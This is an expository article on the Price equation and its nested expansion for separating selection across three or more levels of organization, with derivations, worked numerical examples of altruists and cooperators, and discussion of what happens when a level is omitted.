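# Nested Price equations: separating selection at three or more levels of organization

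## The Price equation with one level and with two

The Price equation is a formula from evolutionary biology for the change in a population's average trait from one generation to the next. It splits the change into selection, which arises because some parents leave more offspring than others, and transmission, which arises because offspring differ from their parents. The formula is especially useful for populations that live in groups, where it separates selection between groups from selection among the members of each group. When groups lie inside larger groups, repeating this separation at each level gives a nested Price equation.

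The equation is named after George Price, who worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project and as an engineer at IBM before moving to the Galton Laboratory in London in 1967 and taking up evolutionary genetics. He died in 1975. In *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, Frank (1995) counts the equation as one of three lasting contributions Price made in those few years.

### Trait, fitness and covariance

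Each parent in a population is given a number, i. The trait zᵢ can be any numerical property of parent i, such as body length. It could also be 1 for carriers of some gene and 0 for everyone else, in which case the population average is the proportion of carriers. Fitness, wᵢ, is the number of descendants parent i leaves over the interval studied.

A weighted average multiplies each value by its share of the whole and adds up the results, as when a final exam counts for 70 percent of a grade. Here qᵢ is the share of the parent population that parent i makes up, so in a population of N equal individuals every share is 1/N. The average trait is z̄ ("z-bar") = Σqᵢzᵢ, where Σ means "add up over all parents," and the average fitness is w̄ ("w-bar") = Σqᵢwᵢ. The letter E in front of a bracket means the same weighted average of whatever is in the bracket.

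Covariance measures how far two quantities go up and down together. For each parent, take the gap between its fitness and the average fitness, multiply it by the gap between its trait and the average trait, and average these products over the population. If parents with high trait values tend to have many descendants, the result is positive; if they tend to have few, it is negative. A little algebra gives a version that is easier to compute, the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

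Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄

### The equation for one level

The quantity of interest is Δz̄, the average trait of the descendants minus the average trait of the parents. Price's bookkeeping files every descendant under its parent. The descendants of parent i make up a share qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the new population, since a parent with twice the average fitness doubles its share. Their average trait is zᵢ + Δzᵢ, where Δzᵢ is the difference between the descendants' average and the parent's own value. So the change is

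Δz̄ = Σqᵢ(wᵢ/w̄)(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σqᵢzᵢ

Multiply through by w̄ and open the bracket:

w̄Δz̄ = Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄ + Σqᵢwᵢ Δzᵢ

The first two items on the right are E(wz) − w̄z̄, which is the covariance. The last item is an average as well, and the line becomes

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

This is the Price equation. The covariance is the selection term. The average that follows is the transmission term, which weights each parent's difference from its descendants by the number of descendants. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, measures fitness relative to the population average, so w̄ equals one and drops out of the left-hand side.

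In the paper that introduced the equation, Price (1970) gave an example from outside genetics. Suppose that students' chances of passing a course vary with their IQ. If nobody's IQ changes during the course, the covariance alone gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who finish. If IQs do change, the difference also includes the second term, which counts changes only among the finishers because a student who quits has a fitness of zero.

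The covariance also equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of fitness against trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait (its average squared distance from the mean). Selection therefore requires variation in the trait that is associated with differences in fitness, which is Darwin's argument in statistical form. The straight line does not require traits to affect fitness linearly, though some readers have thought it does. As Gardner points out, slope times variance gives the covariance exactly, however badly the line fits the individual points.

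Frank notes that Robertson in 1966 and Li in 1967 independently derived the selection term, a covariance formula, before Price did, and that this term alone is only approximate. Price added the transmission term, which makes the equation exact. He had already included it in his 1970 paper, for gene frequencies, where he remarked that it is zero, apart from accidents of sampling, when eggs and sperm form and unite at random with respect to the gene.

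### Groups as the units

Nothing in the derivation required the units to be organisms. Let them be groups, numbered j, and let each group's fitness Wⱼ and trait Zⱼ be the averages over its members. The same equation holds:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(WΔZ)

The averages are now taken over groups, weighted by group size. The covariance is positive when groups with a high average trait outgrow the others. The second term contains the change within each group, ΔZⱼ, which is the average trait of group j's descendants minus the average trait of group j. Some of that change may also be due to selection, because some members of the group may have had more offspring than others.

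To separate it out, treat a single group as if it were a whole population. Its average fitness is Wⱼ and its average trait changes by ΔZⱼ, so the one-level equation gives

WⱼΔZⱼ = Covⱼ(w, z) + Eⱼ(wΔz)

where the subscript j restricts the covariance and the average to the members of group j. The left-hand side is exactly the quantity that the group equation averages in its second term. Put the right-hand side in its place:

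w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Covⱼ(w, z)] + E[Eⱼ(wΔz)]

The first term is selection between groups. The second is selection within groups, averaged over all groups, and the third is the remaining difference between individual members and their own descendants. Frank describes this step as using the equation to expand itself, since transmission at the group level is itself an evolutionary process with its own selection and transmission. Repeating the expansion gives formulas for three or more levels, as long as the units can be divided into smaller ones.

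In the Price equation, descendants count toward the group their parents came from, even if they disperse and form new groups with individuals from other groups.

In 1970 Price set group selection aside as a case that needed more complex mathematics, and he promised further papers. He published the extension in 1972, in "Extension of Covariance Selection Mathematics." W. D. Hamilton, the biologist who had explained altruism between relatives in the 1960s, used the two-level form in 1975. Khan, in *Innate social aptitudes of man*, goes through Hamilton's paper of the same name, which follows the frequency of one gene in an asexual population divided into subpopulations. Hamilton also noted that the scheme can be shifted down a level, so that the covariance describes selection among individuals and the second term covers events within the genome, such as meiotic drive, in which a gene gets into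 more than its fair share of eggs or sperm.

ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* quotes Hamilton's recollection that he had thought group selection "so ill-defined, so woolly" that a working evolutionist could do without it. Some months before Price died, Hamilton telephoned him to say that, thanks to a group-level extension of Price's formula, he now understood group selection far better than he ever had.

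### Altruists in two groups

In biology, an altruist's behavior reduces its own reproduction and increases that of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes a conflict between levels, because altruists do worse than the selfish members of their own group, but a group with many altruists may do better than a group with few. The two-level equation shows how these two effects balance.

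Suppose twelve asexual organisms live in two groups of six. Without altruism, each would have two offspring. Each altruist has one fewer offspring and enables each of the other five members of its group to have one more. Offspring copy their parents exactly, so the last term of the equation is zero. Let z be 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish organism.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
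| Altruists among the parents | 5 of 6 (83%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Offspring per altruist | 5 | 1 | 4.33 on average |
| Offspring per selfish organism | 7 | 3 | 3.67 on average |
| Altruists among the offspring | 25 of 32 (78%) | 1 of 16 (6%) | 26 of 48 (54%) |

The altruists' share falls within both groups but rises in the population overall, because group A, where most of them live, grows twice as fast as the other group.

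Average fitness is 16/3 in group A and 8/3 in group B, against 4 overall. The average trait is 5/6 in A and 1/6 in B, against 1/2 overall. Group A is 4/3 above the mean in fitness and 1/3 above it in trait, and group B is equally far below on both, so the covariance between groups is 4/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. Within group A, the average product of fitness and trait is 25/6, and subtracting 16/3 × 5/6 gives a covariance of −5/18. The covariance within group B is also −5/18. Adding the between-group covariance and the average within-group covariance gives 4/9 − 5/18 = 1/6. Dividing by the average fitness of 4 gives 1/24, which is the rise in the proportion of altruists from 24/48 to 26/48.

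Hamilton worked out the general condition. Let an altruist give up k units of fitness and add K units in total to the other n − 1 members of its group. Let q be the frequency of altruists, p the frequency of the rest, and F the correlation between two members picked at random from the same group. Each selection term is a slope times a variance:

- Between groups, the slope is K − k and the variance is pq(1 − F + nF)/n.
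- Within groups, the slope is −k − K/(n − 1) and the variance is pq(n − 1)(1 − F)/n.

Multiply and add, and most of it cancels:

w̄Δq = pq(KF − k)

Altruism spreads when K/k is greater than 1/F. In the example, K is 5, k is 1 and F is 1/3, so K/k is 5, which is greater than the required 3. In a large population whose members form groups at random, F is zero and the right-hand side becomes −kpq. The altruists then decline however much they give, because chance alone does not make the groups different enough. When F is 1, every group is uniform, so there is no selection within groups.

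### Two meanings of group fitness

Group A counted as the fitter group because its members had more offspring on average. One could also score a group by the number of new groups it founds. The first approach is called multilevel selection 1 (MLS-1) and the second multilevel selection 2 (MLS-2). MLS-1 describes change in the frequencies of different kinds of member, while MLS-2 describes change in the frequencies of different kinds of group. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, credits Damuth and Heisler (1988) and Okasha (2006) with the distinction and repeats an example of Okasha's. Two groups each have twelve daughter individuals, but the first group's daughters form four groups of three and the second's form three groups of four. The two groups are equally fit when individuals are counted, but the first is fitter when new groups are counted.

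The reverse can happen in the population of twelve. If group A's 32 offspring settle in four groups of eight, and group B's 16 offspring settle in four groups of four, A and B are equally fit by the second measure, although A has twice as many offspring.

Only the first meaning fits the two-level equation. The substitution worked because the group's fitness in one equation and the average fitness of its members in the other were the same number, Wⱼ. The number of daughter groups has no such fixed relation to the members' reproduction. One can still write a Price equation with groups as the units and the number of daughter groups as their fitness, but its second term does not in general expand into selection among members.

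Gardner would remove the choice by defining success as expected long-term genetic contribution to future generations. This total is the same whether one sums it over daughter individuals or daughter groups, but it is much harder to measure than a head count. Counting individuals, the usual practice, is fair only when the offspring have similar prospects, which Gardner thinks unlikely where groups vary in size and their members interact.

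### An identity, true of any data

The derivation used no biology. It needs only a list of parents, a list of descendants, a record of which came from which, and a trait value for each. Given those, the two sides of the equation are equal by arithmetic, whether the units are bacteria, students or, in Frank's example, galaxies with different amounts of a chemical compound. Frank calls the equation "simply a mathematical tautology." No data set can refute it, and if the terms add up to the observed change, that confirms only that the calculation was done correctly.

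Van Veelen and colleagues, who criticize how biologists use the Price equation, have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win the next match by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner, who repeats the comparison, replies that this answer is very informative to a child who is learning what the game is about. On this view, the equation defines selection and was never meant as a prediction. That seems a fair defense of the equation, though it concedes the critics' point about prediction.

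The definition is also broad enough to include the effects of chance. If lightning killed the selfish members of a group, the survivors' advantage would enter the covariance. Gardner describes a refinement that avoids this by replacing the number of offspring actually counted with the number expected beforehand. Researchers disagree about whether a covariance between groups reflects any effect of the groups themselves.

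The equation also cannot predict change over successive generations on its own. As Frank explains, it gives the new average trait but not the new covariance, which is needed to calculate the next generation's change. In the example, what happens to altruism next depends on how the 48 offspring form groups, which the equation does not specify.

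## Deriving the expansion for three or more levels

Substituting the Price equation into its own second term gives an equation for members in groups, and a second substitution adds another level. The standard case is a population of groups that contain subgroups of members, such as villages that contain households of people.

### Labels for three levels

The index i labels groups, j labels subgroups within a group, and k labels members within a subgroup. The trait of member k in subgroup j of group i is zᵢⱼₖ, and that member's fitness is wᵢⱼₖ. Dropping an index gives an average, so zᵢⱼ is the average trait of the members of subgroup j in group i, and zᵢ is the average trait of all the members of group i. Fitness averages are written the same way, so wᵢ and zᵢ are the W and Z of the two-level equation.

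Borgstede (2024), in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, marks each covariance and average with the letter of the units it runs over, and the same notation helps here. Covᵢ compares all the groups in the population, Covⱼ compares the subgroups of a single group, and Covₖ compares the members of a single subgroup. (In the two-level equation, the subscript on Cov named the group that the members belonged to.)

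### The two substitutions

Begin with the groups as the units:

w̄Δz̄ = Covᵢ(wᵢ, zᵢ) + Eᵢ(wᵢΔzᵢ)

For a single group, with its subgroups as the units, the equation is

wᵢΔzᵢ = Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ) + Eⱼ(wᵢⱼΔzᵢⱼ)

Substitute this into the first equation, as in the two-level case:

w̄Δz̄ = Covᵢ(wᵢ, zᵢ) + Eᵢ[Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ) + Eⱼ(wᵢⱼΔzᵢⱼ)]

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which gives

w̄Δz̄ = Covᵢ(wᵢ, zᵢ) + Eᵢ[Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)] + Eᵢ[Eⱼ(wᵢⱼΔzᵢⱼ)]

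The last term now contains wᵢⱼΔzᵢⱼ, the fitness of a subgroup times the change in its average trait. Treat a single subgroup as a population of members:

wᵢⱼΔzᵢⱼ = Covₖ(wᵢⱼₖ, zᵢⱼₖ) + Eₖ(wᵢⱼₖΔzᵢⱼₖ)

Substitute again:

w̄Δz̄ = Covᵢ(wᵢ, zᵢ) + Eᵢ[Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)] + Eᵢ[Eⱼ(Covₖ(wᵢⱼₖ, zᵢⱼₖ) + Eₖ(wᵢⱼₖΔzᵢⱼₖ))]

Separate the sum inside the last bracket as before:

w̄Δz̄ = Covᵢ(wᵢ, zᵢ) + Eᵢ[Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)] + Eᵢ[Eⱼ(Covₖ(wᵢⱼₖ, zᵢⱼₖ))] + Eᵢ[Eⱼ(Eₖ(wᵢⱼₖΔzᵢⱼₖ))]

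The final item averages over the members of each subgroup, then over the subgroups of each group, then over the groups. With the right weights this is the same as one average over every member of the population, E(wΔz). The three-level equation is therefore

w̄Δz̄ = Covᵢ(wᵢ, zᵢ) + Eᵢ[Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)] + Eᵢ[Eⱼ(Covₖ(wᵢⱼₖ, zᵢⱼₖ))] + E(wΔz)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Covᵢ(wᵢ, zᵢ) | Selection among groups |
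| Eᵢ[Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)] | Selection among the subgroups of the same group, averaged over groups |
| Eᵢ[Eⱼ(Covₖ(wᵢⱼₖ, zᵢⱼₖ))] | Selection among the members of the same subgroup, averaged over all subgroups |
| E(wΔz) | Differences between members and their own descendants |

### Any number of levels

Each substitution replaces a transmission term with a selection term and a new transmission term one level down. The one-level equation has one term of each kind. A hierarchy with L levels takes L − 1 substitutions, so it has L selection terms and still only one transmission term:

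w̄Δz̄ = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(L) + E(wΔz)

Level 1 consists of the largest units, and level L consists of the members. S(1) is the covariance between fitness and trait among the largest units. For any lower level h, S(h) is this covariance among the level h units within each level h − 1 unit, averaged over all level h − 1 units.

The analyst decides where to stop the expansion. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, a paper on what learning algorithms and natural selection have in common, Frank (2025) suggests groups, subgroups, individuals and parts within individuals as one possible sequence. He leaves open whether the values at the lowest level are averages over something smaller.

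### Why the substitution needs absolute fitness

The left side of the Price equation is average fitness, w̄, times the change in the average trait. The second term on the right averages products of the same form for the units one level down, so the equation can be applied again to each of those products. Without the fitness factor, the forms would not match. Frank sets average fitness to one in most of his 2025 paper, but he restores w̄ before starting the recursion.

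Dividing every fitness in the population by the same number keeps the equation valid, because both sides scale by the same factor. Frank's *The Price equation program* (2018) writes the two-level equation this way, with each group's fitness expressed relative to all the other groups. Rescaling fitness separately inside each group, so that its members average one, causes an error. The equation for a single group then yields Δzᵢ, but the equation for the level above requires wᵢΔzᵢ. Using Δzᵢ there would give equal weight to two groups that started at the same size, even if one doubled and the other shrank by half.

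The twelve altruistic and selfish organisms from the two-level example show how large the error can be. The proportion of altruists fell by 5/96 in group A and by 10/96 in group B. Group A produced 32 of the 48 offspring, so its change should count for two-thirds and group B's for one-third, which gives an average fall of 0.069. Selection between groups raised the proportion by 4/9 ÷ 4, or 0.111, so the net rise is 0.042, which matches the true rise of 1/24. Weighting the groups equally because each began with six members would give an average fall of 0.078 and a net rise of only 0.033.

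Two equivalent repairs are to multiply each group's result by wᵢ before averaging over groups, as the derivation above does automatically, or to weight each group by its share of the descendants, qᵢwᵢ/w̄, where qᵢ is its share of the parents. Frank (2012) takes the second route in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. He divides the covariance inside each group by that group's average fitness, and the factor qᵢwᵢ in the outer sum cancels this division. The last sum in the passage adds up the subgroups' values of wᵢⱼΔzᵢⱼ without their frequencies, so for calculations each value must first be multiplied by the subgroup's share of the group.

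### Weights when groups differ in size

Let N be the number of parents in the population, nᵢ the number in group i and nᵢⱼ the number in subgroup j of that group. In an average over groups, group i has weight nᵢ/N. In an average over the subgroups of group i, each subgroup has weight nᵢⱼ/nᵢ. A member has weight 1/nᵢⱼ within its subgroup. Multiplying the three weights gives

(nᵢ/N) × (nᵢⱼ/nᵢ) × (1/nᵢⱼ) = 1/N

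The triple average in the derivation reduces to E(wΔz) because the sizes of the groups and subgroups cancel and every member counts equally in the population as a whole.

Suppose twelve parents live in two groups, and each group has two subgroups:

| Unit | Parents | Weight within the next larger unit | Weight in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 8 | 8/12 | 8/12 |
| Group 1, first subgroup | 6 | 6/8 | 6/12 |
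| Group 1, second subgroup | 2 | 2/8 | 2/12 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Group 2, first subgroup | 3 | 3/4 | 3/12 |
| Group 2, second subgroup | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

The weights count parents rather than descendants because the fitness in every term already counts descendants. Weighting by descendants as well would count a group's growth twice.

When groups differ in size, weighting them equally changes which average the Price equation describes. If one group has nine parents with an average trait of 0.4 and another has three with an average of 0.8, the population average is 0.5, but the average of the two group averages is 0.6. A Price equation that counts each group once correctly describes the change in the second average, but its terms will not add up to the change in the first.

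The covariances also need the same kind of average throughout. Many statistical programs divide by n − 1 when they calculate a covariance, to estimate its value in a larger population. The Price equation describes only the parents listed, so the divisor is n. For a subgroup of two members, dividing by n − 1 would give twice the correct value. The covariance within a subgroup of one is zero, and so is the covariance between subgroups in a group with only one subgroup.

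An analyst can give parents unequal weights. Gardner mentions giving physically larger individuals more weight, and a group's weight is then the sum of its members' weights. Parents can also be weighted by reproductive value, the relative genetic contribution an individual makes to the future population, which usually differs between juveniles and adults. Borgstede explains that the algebra holds for any set of weights, but that reproductive values have a special status in evolutionary theory. A nested calculation with such weights remains exact if the analyst uses them in every average, including the one that defines z̄.

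### Two conditions on the hierarchy

Every member must belong to exactly one subgroup, and every subgroup to exactly one group. Otherwise the weights do not multiply to 1/N and some parents count more than once. Overlapping membership, which is common in AI systems, needs separate treatment. This condition applies only to how the analyst labels the parents. The groups need not have any spatial or biological meaning, as Frank notes in his 2012 paper.

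The second condition is that a group's trait is the average of its members' traits. In the equation for a single group, Δzᵢ is the change in that average. If the group's trait were something else, such as the shape of a colony, its change would be a different number and the substitution would fail.

As in the two-level equation, a group's fitness must also be the average of its members' fitnesses. Simpson, Halling and Leventhal (2025), in *Levels of selection and macroevolution in organisms, colonies, and species*, accept that this assumption has been useful in models but think that biologists have adopted it uncritically. They argue that the assumption makes it easy to explain away selection among groups as selection among members, and that selection among species can be dismissed in the same way. Following the biologist Leigh Van Valen, they would include expansion as a component of fitness.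 On their account, differences in births and deaths at one level produce differences in expansion at the next level up. The wᵢ of the nested equation already measures one kind of expansion, the growth in a group's membership. It doesn't count the new groups that form, so the objection is strongest where their number matters.

The lowest level also needs fitness values of its own. Borgstede applies the recursion within the individual. The lower units are episodes of behavior, and the trait might be the share of time an animal spends at each food patch. The expansion is valid, but an animal survives or dies as a whole, so fitness cannot vary between its episodes and the covariance among them would be zero. Borgstede therefore replaces each episode's fitness with a regression prediction based on events that tend to accompany survival. The result is informative about learning only if the prediction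 is good, and a valid expansion does not ensure that it is.

### Variance at each level

The three-level equation and the one-level equation for the same members have the same left side and the same transmission term. The three selection terms must therefore add up to the ordinary covariance between members' fitness and their trait:

Cov(w, z) = Covᵢ(wᵢ, zᵢ) + Eᵢ[Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)] + Eᵢ[Eⱼ(Covₖ(wᵢⱼₖ, zᵢⱼₖ))]

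Statisticians call this the law of total covariance, and Gardner uses its two-level form to separate selection between groups from selection within them. It holds for any pair of measurements. Put the trait in place of fitness, and each covariance becomes the covariance of the trait with itself, which is its variance:

Var(z) = Varᵢ(zᵢ) + Eᵢ[Varⱼ(zᵢⱼ)] + Eᵢ[Eⱼ(Varₖ(zᵢⱼₖ))]

The total variance of the trait is the sum of the variance among group means, the average variance among subgroup means within a group, and the average variance among members within a subgroup. Frank gives a two-level version for several traits, replacing each variance with a matrix of variances and covariances.

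Each selection term equals the variance at its level times the slope of fitness on the trait at that level. Below the top level, this slope is an average that gives more weight to units with more internal variance. If all groups have the same average trait value, selection among groups is zero, no matter how much they differ in fitness.

In the population of twelve altruistic and selfish organisms, the total variance is 1/4, made up of 1/9 between groups and 5/36 within them. Altruism spreads even though less than half of the variance lies between groups, because the slope is 4 between groups and −2 within them.

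Variance in fitness splits in the same way. The absolute value of a selection term also cannot exceed the square root of the product of the fitness and trait variances at that level. The between-group term in the example reaches this limit, as it always does with two groups that differ in both trait and fitness, because two points lie on a straight line.

These limits are usually tightest at the highest levels. If the members of a very large population form subgroups of ten at random, and these subgroups then form groups of ten subgroups at random, on average 90 percent of the trait variance lies among members of the same subgroup, 9 percent among subgroups of the same group, and 1 percent among groups. If subgroups had no effect of their own, selection among groups would need a slope 90 times as steep to cancel selection among members. The proportions change if relatives stay together or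 members choose companions like themselves, because both processes shift variance to higher levels.

### General versions of the recursion

Arnold and Fristrup (1982), in *The Theory of Evolution by Natural Selection*, applied expanded Price equations to alleles (variants of a gene), individuals and species. All three reproduce or branch, persist for a time and pass on their characteristics, and Arnold and Fristrup thought these properties were enough for selection at any level. They hoped that a common scheme would let biologists apply ideas from one level to another while still studying the mechanisms specific to each.

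They also warned that choosing a single measure of change limits how processes at other levels can appear. In the notation used here, tracking the average trait of organisms makes species selection a covariance among species averages, weighted by population size. If each species is instead counted once, selection among organisms appears only through the changes it causes within species. Both methods are correct, but they give different amounts of species selection.

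Frank's 2012 account is more abstract. His index i can label any set of things, each of which may itself be a set, so zᵢ can be expanded into zᵢⱼ and then zᵢⱼₖ by the same principle. Frank says that all modern conceptual insights about group selection derive from this recursion. This is a strong historical claim, and he grants that biologists could have analyzed the same problems without the Price equation.

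Up to this point the quantity that changes has always been an average. Frank and Godsoe (2020), in *The generalized Price equation*, extend the method to other statistics that depend on the frequencies and traits in a population. They first let the frequencies change while the traits stay fixed, and then let the traits change at the new frequencies. Take the statistic 1/z̄. Write z* for the average after the first step and z̄′ for the average after both. Then

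Δ(1/z̄) = −(1/z*) × [(z* − z̄)/z̄ + (z̄′ − z*)/z̄′]

If the units are groups, z* − z̄ is the change due to selection among them. The difference z̄′ − z* is the second term of the ordinary Price equation, divided by average fitness, and the analyst can expand it into selection at lower levels as before.

This formula covers the harmonic mean, which is one divided by the average of the reciprocals. The harmonic mean of 2 and 6 is 3, whereas their ordinary average is 4. Frank and Godsoe note that when mating takes place in local patches, the level of inbreeding often follows the harmonic mean number of females per patch. They also apply the general method to indices of biological diversity. With this method, the selection terms for different levels do not always add together, because some statistics combine the changes in trait through a different function.

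LaGatta's preprint *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) describes the population by a measure, a rule that assigns a size to every part of a set, instead of assuming that the population is a list. A measure can count separate individuals, but it can also describe something spread continuously over space, such as a fungus. LaGatta's multilevel theorem concerns two processes in succession. If the first leads from each group to its members and the second from each member to its offspring, the theorem splits selection in the second process into a covariance among groups and an average covariance within them. The theorem also covers Rice's equation for random change, with the possible values of an uncertain quantity in place of groups.

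The theorem's terms can mislead when groups differ in size, because LaGatta defines a group's conditional mean as its average multiplied by its relative size. Suppose one group has nine members and another has three, and that all twelve have a trait of 1 and the same fitness. If the measure counts each group once, the relative sizes are 1.5 and 0.5. The theorem then gives a covariance of 0.25 among groups and −0.25 within them, although no selection has occurred at either level. These sum to the correct total of zero, but each reflects only the difference in size. The usual terms return if the measure weights the groups by their sizes, nine and three, and the first process only spreads each group's total evenly over its members.

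## A worked example, and what happens when a level is left out

This invented population is small enough to check by hand. Sixteen asexual organisms live in two groups, A and B, each with two subgroups of four. The trait z is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and for now each offspring has the same z as its parent.

| Subgroup | Cooperators | Defectors | Average trait | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
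| A1 | 4, with 2 offspring each | none | 1 | 2 |
| A2 | 2, with 0 offspring each | 2, with 1 offspring each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 2, with 3 offspring each | 2, with 4 offspring each | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| B2 | none | 4, with 2 offspring each | 0 | 2 |

Group A has an average trait value of 0.75 and an average fitness of 1.25. Group B has averages of 0.25 and 2.75, and the whole population has averages of 0.5 and 2. All units at the same level are the same size, so every average below is unweighted.

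### The three selection terms

Group A's average fitness is 0.75 below the population average, and its average trait value is 0.25 above. Group B differs by the same amounts in the opposite directions. Multiplying the two differences gives −0.1875 for each group, so selection among groups is −0.1875. The negative sign means that the more cooperative group grows more slowly.

Among the subgroups within each group, the relationship is reversed. A1 is 0.75 above group A's average fitness and 0.25 above its average trait value, and A2 is equally far below on both, which gives a covariance of +0.1875. B1 and B2 differ from group B's averages by the same amounts, so the average covariance over the two groups is also +0.1875.

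A1 and B2 contain only one type each, so there is no selection among their members. In A2 and B1, a cooperator has one offspring fewer than a defector, which puts it 0.5 below the subgroup's average fitness and 0.5 above its average trait value. The covariance between fitness and trait value in each is −0.25. Averaged over all four subgroups, selection among members is −0.125.

The sum of the three terms is −0.1875 + 0.1875 − 0.125 = −0.125. Dividing by the average fitness of 2 gives a change of −0.0625 in the proportion of cooperators. A direct count gives the same result. The cooperators of A1 leave eight offspring, those of A2 none and those of B1 six, so the proportion goes from 8 of 16 to 14 of 32, or from 0.5 to 0.4375.

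### Leaving out the groups

If an analyst has records of the four subgroups but does not know that they belong to larger groups, the top term becomes the covariance between trait and fitness across all four subgroups, which is zero. A1 and B2 differ as much as possible in their trait, but both have an average fitness of 2. A2 and B1 differ sevenfold in fitness, but half the members of each are cooperators.

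The term for members is still −0.125, so the total is correct. The other two selection terms are each larger than the one for members, but they cancel exactly, so the analyst would probably conclude, wrongly, that selection takes place only among the members of a subgroup.

### Leaving out the subgroups

Now suppose the analyst knows the groups but not the subgroups. Selection among groups is still −0.1875. Within group A, the average product of fitness and trait is 1, and subtracting 1.25 × 0.75 leaves a covariance of +0.0625. The same calculation for group B, 0.75 − 2.75 × 0.25, also gives +0.0625. Selection within groups therefore appears to favor cooperators, although cooperators have lower fitness in every subgroup that contains both types.

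In group A, cooperators average 1.33 offspring and defectors 1, because four of the six cooperators live in A1, the better subgroup. In group B, cooperators average 3 and defectors 2.67, because four of the six defectors live in B2, the worse subgroup. Across the whole population, however, cooperators average 1.75 and defectors 2.25. So cooperators do worse overall, better within each group, and worse again within each mixed subgroup. Each of these two reversals is an instance of Simpson's paradox.

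The averages for group A are arithmetically correct, but philosophers disagree about what one may infer from them. *The “averaging fallacy” and the levels of selection* (2004) compares two well-known arguments about when averaging fitness across settings can support a conclusion about the level of selection. Sober and Lewontin's argument concerns the fitness of a gene averaged over genotypes, and Sober and Wilson's concerns the fitness of individuals averaged over groups. Taken at face value, the two arguments are incompatible.

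### Where the missing term goes

In both cases, leaving out a level adds its term to the term for the next level down. Without the groups, −0.1875 and +0.1875 sum to zero. Without the subgroups, +0.1875 and −0.125 sum to +0.0625.

This follows from the law of total covariance. An analyst who does not know about the subgroups calculates one covariance among all the members of each group, and the average of these covariances is the sum of the subgroup and member terms. In the notation for any number of levels, leaving out level h replaces S(h) and S(h + 1) with their sum, and no other term changes. If the top level is left out, level 2 becomes the top level and its term becomes S(1) + S(2). If the bottom level is left out, there is no selection term below it, so S(L) is added to the transmission term.

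| Levels on record | Groups | Subgroups | Members | Transmission | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | −0.1875 | +0.1875 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Subgroups and members | | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Groups and members | −0.1875 | | +0.0625 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Members only | | | −0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Groups and subgroups | −0.1875 | +0.1875 | | −0.125 | −0.125 |

Two neighboring terms cancel only if they are equal in size and opposite in sign. If they have opposite signs and the missing term is larger, the sign reverses. If they have the same sign, the combined term has the right sign but is too large for either level alone.

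Leaving out the subgroup level moves none of its selection up to the group level, because a group's average fitness and average trait are the same however its members divide into subgroups. In multilevel statistical models, some of the omitted level's variance does move up. Education researchers use these models to estimate how much of the variance in test scores belongs to schools, classrooms and students, but they often know only which school a student attends, not which classroom. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2011) explain in *Designing and Analyzing Studies That Randomize Schools to Estimate Intervention Effects* that when the model has no classrooms, part of their variance moves down to students and part moves up to schools. They use a formula that Moerbeek derived in 2004, in which the share of classroom variance that moves up is (N − 1)/(KN − 1) for K classrooms per school and N students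 per classroom. For two classrooms of four students, this is 3/7, or 43 percent.

The upward part arises because these models estimate an underlying difference between schools. They start with the observed variance of school averages and subtract the amount that variation among students would produce by chance. Students who share a classroom tend to have similar scores, so school averages vary by more than the subtraction allows for, and the excess remains in the estimated difference between schools. The Price terms involve no such subtraction.

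Zhu and colleagues used four sets of school data to study the overall effect of programs assigned to whole schools, and found that leaving out the classrooms made almost no difference in nearly all situations. Leaving out a level is just as safe for an analyst who wants only the total change from a Price equation, but not for one who wants to know the level at which selection occurred.

The two methods also differ in that variances, unlike selection terms, cannot be negative and so cannot cancel. *Cross-classified multilevel models* (2019) warns that when students belong to both a school and a neighborhood, with neither grouping nested in the other, ignoring neighborhoods will typically make schools look too important. Leaving out a level of selection can also make the remaining levels look less important than they are, or give them the wrong sign.

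### Missing levels in bacteria and yuccas

Chuang et al. (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, produced the same kind of reversal in the laboratory with two engineered strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producers made a signaling molecule that switched on antibiotic resistance in themselves and their neighbors. Nonproducers used the signal without using resources to make it. The researchers mixed the strains in different proportions, grew each mixture in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours, and then pooled the ten cultures that had contained both strains.

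Nonproducers grew faster than producers in every mixture. But cultures that started with more producers grew much larger, with a correlation of 0.988 between a culture's initial proportion of producers and its final size. In the pooled population, the proportion of producers rose by 0.105 on average over 19 trials. Someone with only the pooled counts would conclude that producing the signal benefited the cell that produced it.

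This result depended on timing. If the cultures had grown until they ran out of room, they would all have reached similar sizes, and the positive term among cultures would have disappeared. The cultures also had to differ enough in composition. Chuang et al. showed that chance could produce these differences. They diluted a population so heavily that only a few cells founded each new culture, then grew the cultures, pooled them and repeated the process. Producers rose from 10 percent of the population to more than 95 percent over several rounds.

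The reversal is not inevitable. Penn and colleagues looked for it in small colonies of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and found no evidence of it, according to *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation*. The producers in that species released siderophores, molecules that collect iron.

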